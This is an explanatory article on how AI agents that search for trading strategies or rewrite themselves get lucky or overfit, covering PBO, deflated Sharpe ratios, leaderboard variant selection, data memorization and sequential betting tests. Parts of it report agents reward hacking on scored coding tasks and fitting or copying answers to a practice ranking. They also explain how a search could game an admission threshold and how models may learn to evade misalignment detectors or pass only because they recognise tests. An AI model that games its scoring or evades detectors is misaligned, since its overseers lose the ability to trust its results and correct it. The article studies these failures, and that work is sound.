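These scores come from new attempts made after the search ended, so they exclude the luck in the runs the search used to choose an agent. They can still reflect adaptation to the tasks themselves, which appears modest. On banking, the gains were larger on the tasks that guided the search, as expected from overfitting. On coding, the agents improved on the test tasks but got worse on the validation tasks. Noise could explain that reversal, since there were only about 20 validation tasks and two original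 agents as the baseline. Average gains on unseen tasks were only one or two points, and a search that relied on a single lucky run could easily report much more.

Many of the changes had a real effect, though. Wang and colleagues isolated individual features of eight evolved agents and compared them with generic reminders, such as telling the agent to check its results. The features improved reliability more than the reminders did in 15 of 16 comparisons. But eight of the eleven agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt, and a selection score based only on success doesn't include that cost.

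The score can also be a poor guide to which agent the system should improve next. Wang and colleagues used the same procedure to modify the four evolved agents in each combination of benchmark and agent type. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four groups. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine based on a similar finding. The new system judges an agent's potential by the scores of its descendants instead of its own score alone. Pooling several agents' scores should also reduce the influence of one lucky result.

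Wang and colleagues used their findings to design a new method, which achieved the highest reliability in all four settings. The result is encouraging but may be inflated, because they designed the method after analysing how competing methods performed on the same two benchmarks.

### Research agents that improved outside the search

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of general improvement. Its system rewrites an agent that carries out AI research tasks, such as training models and improving algorithms. The agent sees only a public score while it works on a task, so it cannot tune its solution to the private data later used to grade it. But the system keeps a rewrite only if the average private grade improves, so the private data are still selection data in the terms used for trading strategies.

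In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues regard the repeated improvements as evidence of a sustained trend, but the number of improvements is weak evidence, because in a random sequence of 100 scores with no trend, about four scores after the first would set a new record. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over the three runs was also about four.

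Part of the higher grade may also have come from a repair to the test. The scoring program for one task failed on every case if a single case crashed, and the final agent contained a patch that fixed this. This was a reasonable correction, but it could raise the grade without making the agent better at research. The agent also acquired a rule meant to avoid solutions with a lucky high score, but when the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

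Four benchmarks that played no part in the selection are a much better test. They covered programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the search. The final agent beat the original on all four, and it matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years, so the improvement was not only luck on the selection tasks. It is less certain that the agents kept improving throughout the run, because one from the middle did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, despite its lower selection grade. Some of the later gains in the grade may have been noise, or the later changes may have suited some kinds of task better than others.

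The agents also became less likely to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, which is known as *reward hacking*. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, then put those programs into complete training runs to check whether the speed-up held. The original agent reward hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent) and the final agent in 12 (32 per cent), compared with 15 (39 per cent) for the agent built by engineers. The search had never measured this behaviour. An instruction added during the run may have contributed to the fall, because it reminds the model that private data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions, but the researchers could not determine which changes were responsible. The reduction is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there are few cases and they overlap, since the same program can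 appear in several training runs. The three-case difference between the final agent and the engineers' agent could easily be chance.

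## What if every candidate and every team is scored on the same data?

PBO can't detect an advantage or a flaw that all the candidates share. Using the same data for everyone also makes it harder to estimate how much of a good score is luck, because other teams may have already searched that data, and the language model that runs the search may have been trained on text about it.

### A rising market lifts every candidate

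Write the return of candidate $n$ in period $t$ as

$$r_{t,n} = m_t + a_{t,n}$$

where $m_t$ is a shock common to all candidates and $a_{t,n}$ is specific to one. If the score is the average return, the common shock adds the same amount to every score in any half of the record. The ranks stay the same, and so does PBO. (With the Sharpe ratio the shock does not cancel exactly, because it also changes each candidate's volatility.)

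Candidates usually take different amounts of the shared risk, and PBO can then favour the one that takes the most. Suppose three strategies that involve no skill hold 100, 70 and 40 per cent of their money in an index fund and the rest in cash that earns nothing. The market rises for four quarters and then falls.

| Share in the index fund | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Following year |
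|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | −20.0 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.8 | −14.0 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | −8.0 |

If the score is the sum of the returns, the first strategy wins both halves of all six splits. PBO and the probability of loss are both zero, yet this strategy loses the most in the following year. If the 20 per cent fall had come in the fourth quarter instead, the winner of each half would have finished last in the other half, and PBO would have been 1. CSCV can test how a strategy performs in a falling market only if the record contains one.

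These three strategies would have the same Sharpe ratio because their returns are exact multiples of one another. But a strategy that favours one sector or fast-growing companies can have a high Sharpe ratio while those shares keep rising.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much of the return of language-model traders came from such exposures. *Beta* is how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. *Alpha* is the return left after subtracting the part that came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth. Six models traded 56 large US stocks in the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, the exposures made up 78 per cent of the return when each part was measured by its absolute value.

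A single run is a weak test, because its alpha has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to 0.1, which suggests little or no skill in choosing stocks. All six models lost less than the index in 2022, mainly because they held much of their money in cash. Avoiding growth companies also helped that year, but in 2020 the agents that favoured those companies earned the most.

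The stock list was another shared advantage. Wang chose companies that are large today, which leaves out those that have since shrunk. An equal investment in each of the 56 stocks returned 40.1 per cent in 2020, against 17.2 per cent for the index. Every strategy that picks from this list gets some of that benefit, so comparing the strategies can't reveal it.

Benchmarks for AI systems have similar problems. A grading error that fails correct answers may lower every candidate's score without changing the ranking. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a dozen Python projects, so two random halves contain much the same projects. A coding agent adapted to those projects would do well on both. Researchers could keep each project within one half, but no split of these tasks can show how the agent would do in a different programming language.

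### A practice year that pointed the wrong way

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, give a clear example of selection data from an unusual period. Their agents built models to predict which futures contracts would do best over the next 20 trading days, with the dates and the contracts' names hidden. The agents had a long training history, a practice year on which they could see their scores, and four later years whose answers they never saw.

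One experiment ran each of four Claude models five times on each of ten prompts. Of the valid runs, 96 per cent had a negative score on the practice year, but 98 per cent had positive scores in all four later years. In another experiment, agents staked virtual money on their models. Across 361 of these models, the correlation between the practice score and the average later score was −0.62, so choosing the top scorer on the practice year tended to pick a worse model. Some agents reversed their predictions to suit the practice year. Agents lost on 24 of the 25 stakes placed on reversed predictions, but on only 16 of 714 other stakes.

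Dividing the practice year into blocks would probably not have revealed the problem. If the unusual pattern lasted for most of the year, a reversed model would have done well in both halves of most splits. The useful evidence was in the training history, where some of these agents' own tests had favoured the original predictions, but those agents ignored it.

Repeating the experiment with more agents adds little evidence, because they all face the same market. In one test, eight agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had such similar results that Bencsik and colleagues count them as about 1.2 independent agents. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) ran their trading system with 20 random seeds, and it beat the index every time. Its Sharpe ratio averaged 1.40, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across seeds. But all 20 runs covered the same 145 trading days, and the standard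 error of a Sharpe ratio over a period that short is about 1.3. The index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.64, so the system's lead could easily be luck.

Neighbouring rows can also share data. Some of Bencsik and colleagues' agents tested their models on randomly chosen days from the training history. Each day's target was a 20-day return, so a test day had nearly the same outcome as the days next to it, which were often in the training set. Of the 28 runs that did this, 26 reported a correlation with the target more than 0.2 above what they later achieved, although true correlations were typically only 0.11 or 0.12. Runs that tested on a later period reported correlations close to those they later achieved. CSCV keeps neighbouring days together in blocks, so only the edges overlap, but a gap between blocks would still be sensible for targets that span many days.

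### Trials that other teams ran

A trial ledger records only one team's search, but thousands of researchers have studied the same decades of prices. Each may honestly report only the strategies they tried themselves.

Suppose 100 teams each test 100 worthless strategies on the same four years of data, and investors hear only from the team with the best result. That team declares 100 trials, but its result is the best of 10,000. The next table shows the Sharpe ratio to expect from luck, and the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of a winner that scored 2.0. Both are calculated for independent trials whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

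| Number of trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio | DSR of a winner at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.56 |

The winner narrowly misses the usual standard of 0.95 under the declared count and is barely better than luck under the true count. About 57 of the 10,000 worthless strategies would beat the threshold for 100 trials. Different teams often try similar ideas, so the effective number of trials may be well below 10,000, but even 1,000 would raise the threshold considerably.

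Other teams' trials don't always count. If a team designs its strategies without knowing anyone else's results, and would have published whatever it found, 100 is the right number of trials for judging its winner. That number is too low if readers see only the most successful teams, or if the team builds on what others found.

When a team builds on earlier results, its scores include the luck that helped those results get selected. Suppose the best of the 10,000 strategies is published with a Sharpe ratio of 1.93, and a new team tries five small variations on the same four years of data. All five will score about 1.9. With five declared trials and the same assumed spread, the threshold is about 0.6 and the DSR is above 0.99. The new team's ledger lists all five of its own trials but omits the 10,000-strategy search that produced its starting point.

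Held-out data have the same weakness if they are public. Bailey and colleagues think it quite likely that a researcher has already used such data to develop the strategy. Public rankings make copying even easier. At least one of Bencsik and colleagues' agents copied another agent's reversed predictions, which were at the top of the practice ranking.

### Has the model already read the answers?

A language model trained in 2025 may have learned which companies did well in 2021 before it proposes trades for that year. If it has memorized the whole record, PBO will not detect this advantage, just as it did not detect the planted strategy that used the next day's return.

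Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five published trading agents with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' performance in the middle two quarters of 2021 and the second half of 2024. The market rose by 13 to 14 per cent in each period, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 per cent lower in the later period and their total returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower.

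The falls are consistent with memory but don't prove it. Sharpe ratios measured over only six months are very uncertain, and the five agents shared one language model and the same two periods. Their developers may also have designed them using data from before 2024, so selection luck could explain part of the falls.

Li and colleagues also tested memory directly. They asked three language models 2,000 questions about prices and market events between January 2022 and June 2023, such as a company's closing price on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85 to 93 per cent across question types. In another test, they altered the prices, news or indicators that the trading agents received, and the agents kept 69 to 82 per cent of their predictions. The second result is weaker evidence, because an agent may have good reasons to keep a decision when some of its inputs change, and they made no comparison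 with dates the model could not have read about.

*DatedGPT* (2026) isolates the effect better by comparing models trained on text from after the forecast date with models trained only on earlier text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 for one model, from 3.20 to 3.65 for another and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a third. A fourth model, which forecast poorly either way, did not improve. Future text therefore seems to help, but for two of the three models that improved, the gain was much smaller than the falls in *Profit Mirage* would suggest.

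A model can also memorize a period without using that information. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for dates after its training ended. Yet its forecasts did not improve when it was given the companies' names. Wang also compared 43 pairs of trading runs, with names and dates shown in one run and hidden in the other. The runs with names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also held more of the market and did not have a larger number of significant alphas.

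Hiding names and dates is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In *MemTrial* (2026), portfolios from GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal-weight portfolio by 0.13 percentage points a month before the model's training cutoff, even with dates hidden, and trailed it by 0.10 points a month afterwards. The model may have identified the period from the figures, or its approach may have suited the earlier markets. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which neither masking nor instructions to ignore later events prevented recall. Masking can also remove useful information, and *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes evidence that this loss can do more harm than the bias.

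Bencsik and colleagues gave every agent the disguised data and had no comparison version with names, so their study doesn't show how well the disguise works. They also did not test whether a model could identify a period from the features alone.

Data from after the training cutoff avoid the problem if the stated cutoff is accurate. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the dates their vendors gave. An error in that direction is safe, because a test that starts at the stated date starts months after the model's knowledge ends.

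### Public test sets held up better than expected

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, so many expected the published scores to be badly inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked two of the most popular image benchmarks. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and scored existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

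The pattern across models suggests that these drops do not come from severe overfitting. If researchers had merely adapted to the old images, models with better scores on those images should have lost much of their lead on new ones. Instead, each improvement on the old test set came with a larger improvement on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Because the drop was largely common to all the models, a ranking could stay accurate even though every score was more than ten points too high for the new images.

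Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Competitors could repeatedly check their scores on a public ranking, while Kaggle used separate data for the final result. The researchers compared the public and final scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors had an incentive to climb the public ranking.

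Part of the explanation is probably that models resemble one another, as Mania and colleagues found on ImageNet. Large test sets also help. Bertran and colleagues found in the work of coding agents that most good training strategies are simple, which helps too.

These results don't rule out overfitting to a narrow benchmark. Kaggle's two data sets usually come from the same source, so comparing scores on them reveals adaptation to particular examples but not to that source as a whole. The evidence also applies less to language-model benchmarks, which often have only a few hundred tasks.

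Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the effect of luck on such benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and re-ranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, which ranked 173 models, two models tied for first at 79.2 per cent, and about 0.9 points of that was luck. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Some of these seven increases may still have been real improvements, but the score alone is weak evidence for them.

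The 0.9-point estimate covers only luck among the models on the leaderboard. If a developer tested 20 versions on the same tasks and submitted the best, the calculation leaves out the other 19, so the estimate is probably too low.

SWE-bench Verified also had flaws unrelated to selection, which correcting the leader's score for luck would not fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

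### Choosing a variant on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test several private versions of a model there and release only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

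To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a standard error of about 10 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If 27 equally good versions were rated with the same amount of noise, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

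Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many different versions, but they report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Part of the gain is real either way, because some versions are better than others and testing helps to find them. Part of the gain is also real in their second experiment, in which two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

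A model that rates higher on the site may not be better elsewhere, though. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Companies that test more versions also collect more of these prompts. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their judgement.

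The site's operators disputed the findings in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, writing that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark the released model's rating as provisional until it received 2,000 further votes after release. According to The Decoder, they also denied that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage. They promised to make explicit their policy that every provider may test multiple versions.

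The operators are right that fresh votes remove the luck, provided the rating uses only those votes. If the site combines 2,000 votes from the testing period with 2,000 new ones, about half the luck remains. Fresh votes can't remove the advantage of picking the version that best suits the site's visitors. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that an earlier reply had skipped the main issue, which is that the scores of the rejected versions stay hidden and companies have an incentive to keep trying.

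### When a safety evaluation chooses the model

A developer might use the same safety evaluation both to choose which version of a model to release and to argue that it is safe. Suppose 20 versions each give a harmful answer to 5 per cent of prompts of a certain kind, and the developer tests each version on 200 such prompts. If their errors are independent, the version with the fewest failures will have a measured failure rate of about 2.4 per cent. Choosing that version does no harm, because all the versions are equally safe, but the reported rate is about half the true rate.

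The risk grows if training can respond to the evaluation. Matt MacDermott's 2025 essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* distinguishes two uses of a detector for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Training against the detector rewards a model for passing, which it can do by becoming aligned or by learning to evade detection. Validating means training the model without the detector, then using the detector's result only to decide whether to keep the model. This puts much less pressure on the model to evade detection.

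Suppose a training method produces an aligned model 20 per cent of the time, and the detector passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 69 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer discards each failure and starts again with the same method, the chance is still 69 per cent when a model passes, however many attempts it took. Applying a simple pass mark to fresh, independent models does not create the winner's curse that comes from picking the model with the lowest failure rate.

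But developers usually study why a model failed and adjust the training before trying again. This turns repeated attempts into a guided search, even if the detector never supplies a training reward. Some adjustments will make models safer, but others may only help misaligned models to pass. If half the misaligned models pass and nothing else has changed, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls to 31 per cent. If 90 per cent of them pass, it falls to 20 per cent, and the detector provides no information.

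Comparing the versions with one another would not expose this failure. If they all behave well only because they recognise the test, they will pass on any half of it. A second evaluation will help only if they don't recognise it as a test.

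## Can a search be kept from accepting lucky candidates?

Researchers usually correct for luck after a search has ended. An automated search could instead apply a correction while it runs and reject any candidate whose score luck could explain. But a measure that controls what a search keeps also influences what it produces. Bailey and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on this point: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They therefore call using CSCV to guide the search for a best strategy a "gross misuse" of the method.

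A search designed to minimise PBO could lower it without improving any strategy, simply by adding losing strategies to the candidates, like the three steady losers that cut PBO to zero in the earlier example. Bailey and colleagues accept PBO for assessing a selection procedure, but not as the quantity that the procedure optimises.

### A threshold inside the search

In November 2026, Gençay tried a less direct approach. His trading agent still looked for high Sharpe ratios, but it could accept a strategy only if its ratio exceeded the best score to expect from luck, a threshold taken from the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). The software recalculated this threshold after every trial by multiplying the spread of all the scores so far by a factor that grows with the number of trials. When the search ended, it checked the last accepted strategy against the final threshold. If nothing passed, the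 software reported "no certifiable discovery".

This gate is more lenient than the usual DSR test, which requires a DSR of 0.95. A Sharpe ratio just above the threshold gives a DSR just above 0.5. The winner of his earlier main search, whose Sharpe ratio collapsed on held-out data, would have passed the final check.

The gate also has a weakness that a search could exploit. Suppose the ledger holds $N$ scores and the search adds a candidate whose score equals their average. The sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the variance now divides it by $N$ instead of $N-1$, so the spread falls by a fraction of about $1/(2N)$. The trial factor grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so one more trial raises it by a fraction of only $1/(2N\ln N)$. Together, these change the threshold by a fraction of about

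$$-\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

which is negative for any ledger with at least three scores. An average candidate therefore makes the threshold easier to pass.

Suppose 30 candidates have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5. The trial factor is 2.07, so the threshold is 1.04. If the search adds 30 candidates with Sharpe ratios equal to the average, the trial factor rises to 2.35 but the standard deviation falls to 0.35, so the threshold drops to 0.82. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.9 would fail the first threshold but pass the second.

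By the same approximation, adding any score within about 0.85 standard deviations of the average to a ledger of 30 to 100 trials lowers the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of candidates fall in that range. In an ordinary search, occasional extreme scores raise the threshold and offset this, but a search that produced mostly near-copies of mediocre strategies would have few of them.

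Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a minimum value for the spread, which he set at about 0.35 using the scores from eight earlier searches. This floor limits how far the threshold can fall. In the example, it would take effect at the 32nd added candidate, and further copies would then raise the threshold because only the trial factor would change. The second defence never lets the threshold fall, so a few widely scattered early scores can set it too high for the rest of the search. It also discourages unusual ideas once a strategy has been accepted, since they can only raise the threshold that the strategy must pass at the end.

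To test the defences, Gençay inserted 30 near-average candidates into the recorded scores of each of 12 searches. The unprotected threshold fell by a median of 0.18, and the threshold with a floor fell by 0.05. The unprotected gate then accepted a strategy in four of the 12 searches, compared with one search under either defence.

There is little evidence that language models exploit this weakness by themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see the unprotected threshold, 69 per cent of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65 per cent when it could not. Each figure comes from only three searches, and the gap almost disappeared when Gençay defined near-copies slightly differently.

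### How many independent trials were there?

The near-copies also mean that the roughly 100 trials were equivalent to far fewer independent ones, but the number depends on the method. The abstract of Gençay's paper gives 6 to 8, roughly the number of independent patterns in the candidates' returns. The common formula based on average correlation gives 10 to 32 for the same searches. The best of 10 to 32 independent worthless strategies would score 1.5 to 2.1 standard errors above zero on average, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 for the best of 6 to 8.

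The formula can give a high count even when the strategies mostly repeat or reverse one another, because positive and negative correlations cancel out in its average. The pattern count treats a strategy and its exact opposite as one, although trying both gives two chances at a lucky result. The range of 6 to 8 is therefore probably too low for judging how much luck to expect.

Gençay's gate avoids the choice by counting every trial in full. An effective number of trials would fall as the search added near-copies, so both parts of the threshold would shrink. Counting every trial sets the threshold 0.19 to 0.36 higher than the effective numbers would.

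### What the gated searches reported

Gençay ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 on US stocks and exchange-traded funds. Of the 37 searches with a gate, 36 returned no certifiable discovery. All 16 searches without a gate returned a strategy, because they had no option to return none. He then scored every selected strategy on held-out data, including those the gates had blocked. The 95 per cent interval for every strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero.

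This only weakly supports the gate's refusals. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 in each direction, so even a strategy with a moderate real edge would usually have had an interval that included zero. In a small exploratory set of searches that used data from company accounts, the ungated searches chose strategies with held-out Sharpe ratios of 0.52 to 0.77, while the gated searches accepted none, so the gate may have rejected some good strategies there. The one strategy the gate did accept had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, about the same as the 0.60 from holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

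The gate can save money, though. In one version, the search stopped once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after eight or nine trials and cost about \$0.10 each instead of \$1.80. Like nearly all the full-length gated searches, they accepted nothing. But one full-length search found a strategy that passed, and stopping early might have missed it.

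None of the searches contained a strategy that Gençay knew to be good, so the experiment can't show how many good strategies the gate would reject.

### Testing a gate on known answers

*On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) measured this drawback by planting strategies with a real edge among worthless ones. Each simulated search had 40 candidates, five of them with a real edge, and 322 days of selection data. To pass the gate, a strategy had to be profitable in at least three of four sub-periods, stay profitable without its five best days, have enough observations, and reach a DSR of 0.95.

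Any gate that accepts fewer strategies will accept fewer bad ones, even if it rejects at random. Zheng therefore compared the gate with a control that took the top scorer from each search and accepted it at random, at the same rate as the gate. The gate is useful only if a smaller share of its accepted strategies are false than of the control's. The table shows one set of simulations, with real market returns as the background and 400 searches per row.

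| Average t-statistic of the planted edge | False winners without a gate | Searches in which the gate accepted a strategy | False share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 39% | 0% |
| 4.0 | 0.3% | 98% | 0% |

The gate did distinguish real strategies from lucky ones when the edge was weak, but it accepted so few that some of the percentages are unreliable. Zheng writes that gates reduced the share of accepted strategies that were false to zero for weak edges. In another set of simulations, however, that share was 40 per cent for the weakest edge, where the gate accepted only about seven strategies. The random control's share there was 100 per cent, which must be partly bad luck, because in the long run it should match the 59 per cent of winners that were false without a gate. The evidence is better for the next-weakest edge, where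 none of about 19 accepted strategies was false, compared with 24 per cent of winners without a gate. Random acceptance would produce that result less than 1 per cent of the time.

To be this accurate, the gate had to reject many real strategies. At a t-statistic of 1.5, the top scorer was real in 81 per cent of searches, but the gate rejected most of these winners. By the table's figures, the gate is worth using at that strength only if a worthless strategy loses about four times as much as a real one earns. At 2.5, the error rate without the gate was 2 per cent, and the gate accepted nothing in 61 per cent of searches. Zheng concludes that gates are useful only below about 2.5, but that limit depends on one in every eight strategies being real. If real strategies are rarer, more of the winners chosen without a gate will be false, and a gate will be more useful.

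Zheng's first version of the gate rejected everything, including planted strategies with a t-statistic of 4.0. It calculated the criteria from raw returns, which include the market's daily movements. Those movements had a standard deviation of 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the part of the return specific to each strategy, and they cut the t-statistics to about a third of their proper size. Once the market's return was subtracted, the gate accepted a strategy in 98 per cent of searches where the planted strategies had a t-statistic of 4.0.

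An operator who had not planted any real strategies would have seen only that the search found nothing. This matters for Gençay's results, because his gate also uses Sharpe ratios that include the market's return. The gate accepted one strategy, so it doesn't reject everything, but planting a few good strategies would be a much better check.

### A test that allows constant checking

Gates like these test a strategy on the data that the search used to build it. Waiting for new data solves that problem, but if a researcher checks the new results every day and stops at the first significant one, a worthless strategy has another chance each day to pass by luck.

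Statisticians can limit the chance of accepting a lucky strategy by treating the test as a betting game. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each new result, bets part of it that the strategy will make a profit. The amount of money the tester has measures the evidence for the strategy. If the strategy's expected return is never above zero, the bets are never favourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. This limit covers the whole game, so the tester can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

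Benhamou and colleagues use this idea in PROMOTE, their test for trading agents. It also limits the total chance of accepting any worthless rule, however many the agent proposes. Each rule receives a share of a fixed budget when the agent registers it, and a smaller share means that the rule needs more evidence. With a total error limit $\alpha$ and a share $\pi$, the rule must reach $1/(\alpha\pi)$. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the agent registers three rules:

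| Rule | Share of the budget | Evidence needed | Greatest chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 40 | 2.5% |
| B | 1/4 | 80 | 1.25% |
| C | 1/8 | 160 | 0.625% |

The chances add up to 4.375 per cent, and the agent still has an eighth of its budget for later ideas.

Suppose the agent registers rule A on a Friday because it did well over the past month. That month doesn't count, and the evidence starts at 1 on Monday. The test scales each day's return after costs to lie between −1 and 1, then multiplies the evidence by one plus the bet times the scaled return. With a bet of 0.2 and scaled returns of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, the evidence after three days is $1.10 \times 0.94 \times 1.08$, or about 1.12. The rule needs 40. A changed version of the rule needs its own share of the budget, and abandoning a rule doesn't return its share. (PROMOTE itself averages the results of five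 bet sizes, so nobody has to guess the best one in advance.)

With ideal bets, a steady strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of $SR$ needs roughly $2\ln(\text{boundary})/SR^2$ years to reach the boundary. For a Sharpe ratio of 1, that is about seven years for a boundary of 40 and twelve for a boundary of 480.

Benhamou and colleagues first tested PROMOTE on 24 calendar-based rules with equal shares, which gives each rule a boundary of 480. They made 3,000 artificial histories by randomly flipping the sign of each day's real return from 2015 to 2026, which removed any edge. Ordinary significance tests, repeated every day, accepted at least one worthless rule in 94.5 per cent of the histories, compared with 0.0 per cent for PROMOTE.

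That comparison makes PROMOTE look better than it should, because the ordinary tests did not correct for either the 24 rules or the daily checks. Trading costs also gave the worthless rules slightly negative expected returns, which made false acceptances less likely. Even a betting test that gave every rule a boundary of 20, with no shared budget, falsely accepted a rule in only 0.7 per cent of histories.

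A second experiment is more relevant to AI searches. A simulated agent watched 32 random series with expected returns of exactly zero and registered those with the best recent results, so past scores determined both what it tested and when. Repeated ordinary tests made at least one false acceptance in 93.07 per cent of 3,000 runs, compared with 18.4 per cent for the betting test without a shared budget and 1.77 per cent for PROMOTE. The shared budget therefore made a large difference once the agent chose candidates by their past results.

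The researchers also gave one rule a real edge and measured how long PROMOTE took to accept it. The full test period was 2,868 trading days, about eleven years.

| Added annual return, before costs | Chance of acceptance | Median wait when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 days |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 days |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 days |
| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 days |

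Even after eleven years, PROMOTE would usually have missed an extra 9.6 per cent a year, a gain most investors would welcome. A real edge could also disappear in that time. Benhamou and colleagues point out that acceptance doesn't show that a rule still works, and they recommend a separate check before anyone trades on it.

On the actual market record, PROMOTE accepted none of the 24 rules, and the highest evidence value for any of them was 1.93. Only two rules had a positive average return after costs, so few could have been worth accepting.

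### Testing each change to a prompt

Language-model systems can gather evidence much faster, because a new test question takes seconds instead of a day. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a similar betting test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. The current prompt and the new one attempt the same questions, and the test ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. On the others, a win for the new prompt multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The agent adopts the new prompt when the evidence reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8$ is 25.6, but with one loss the new prompt needs ten wins.

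PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5 per cent for each proposal, not for the whole run. If an agent proposes 100 useless changes, the limit allows up to five false acceptances on average. PROMOTE would keep the chance of even one below 5 per cent, but it would require far more evidence for each proposal.

The 5 per cent limit also assumes that the questions did not influence the new prompt. If an agent copied the answers to eight questions into its prompt, it could win eight comparisons in a row and pass without improving on any other questions. PBO fails on guided searches for the same reason. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover how a run reuses its questions, and relies on experiments to show that the method still works.

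In the first experiment, small Qwen models started with an instruction that lowered their accuracy. The agent could remove it, so each run had one large real improvement available. The usual rule of keeping any prompt that scores better accepted an average of three or more changes per run, and 30 to 42 per cent of these brought no improvement on 120 fresh questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the usual rule 54, but the usual rule's results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be luck.

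In the second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, most of them useless, and the smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

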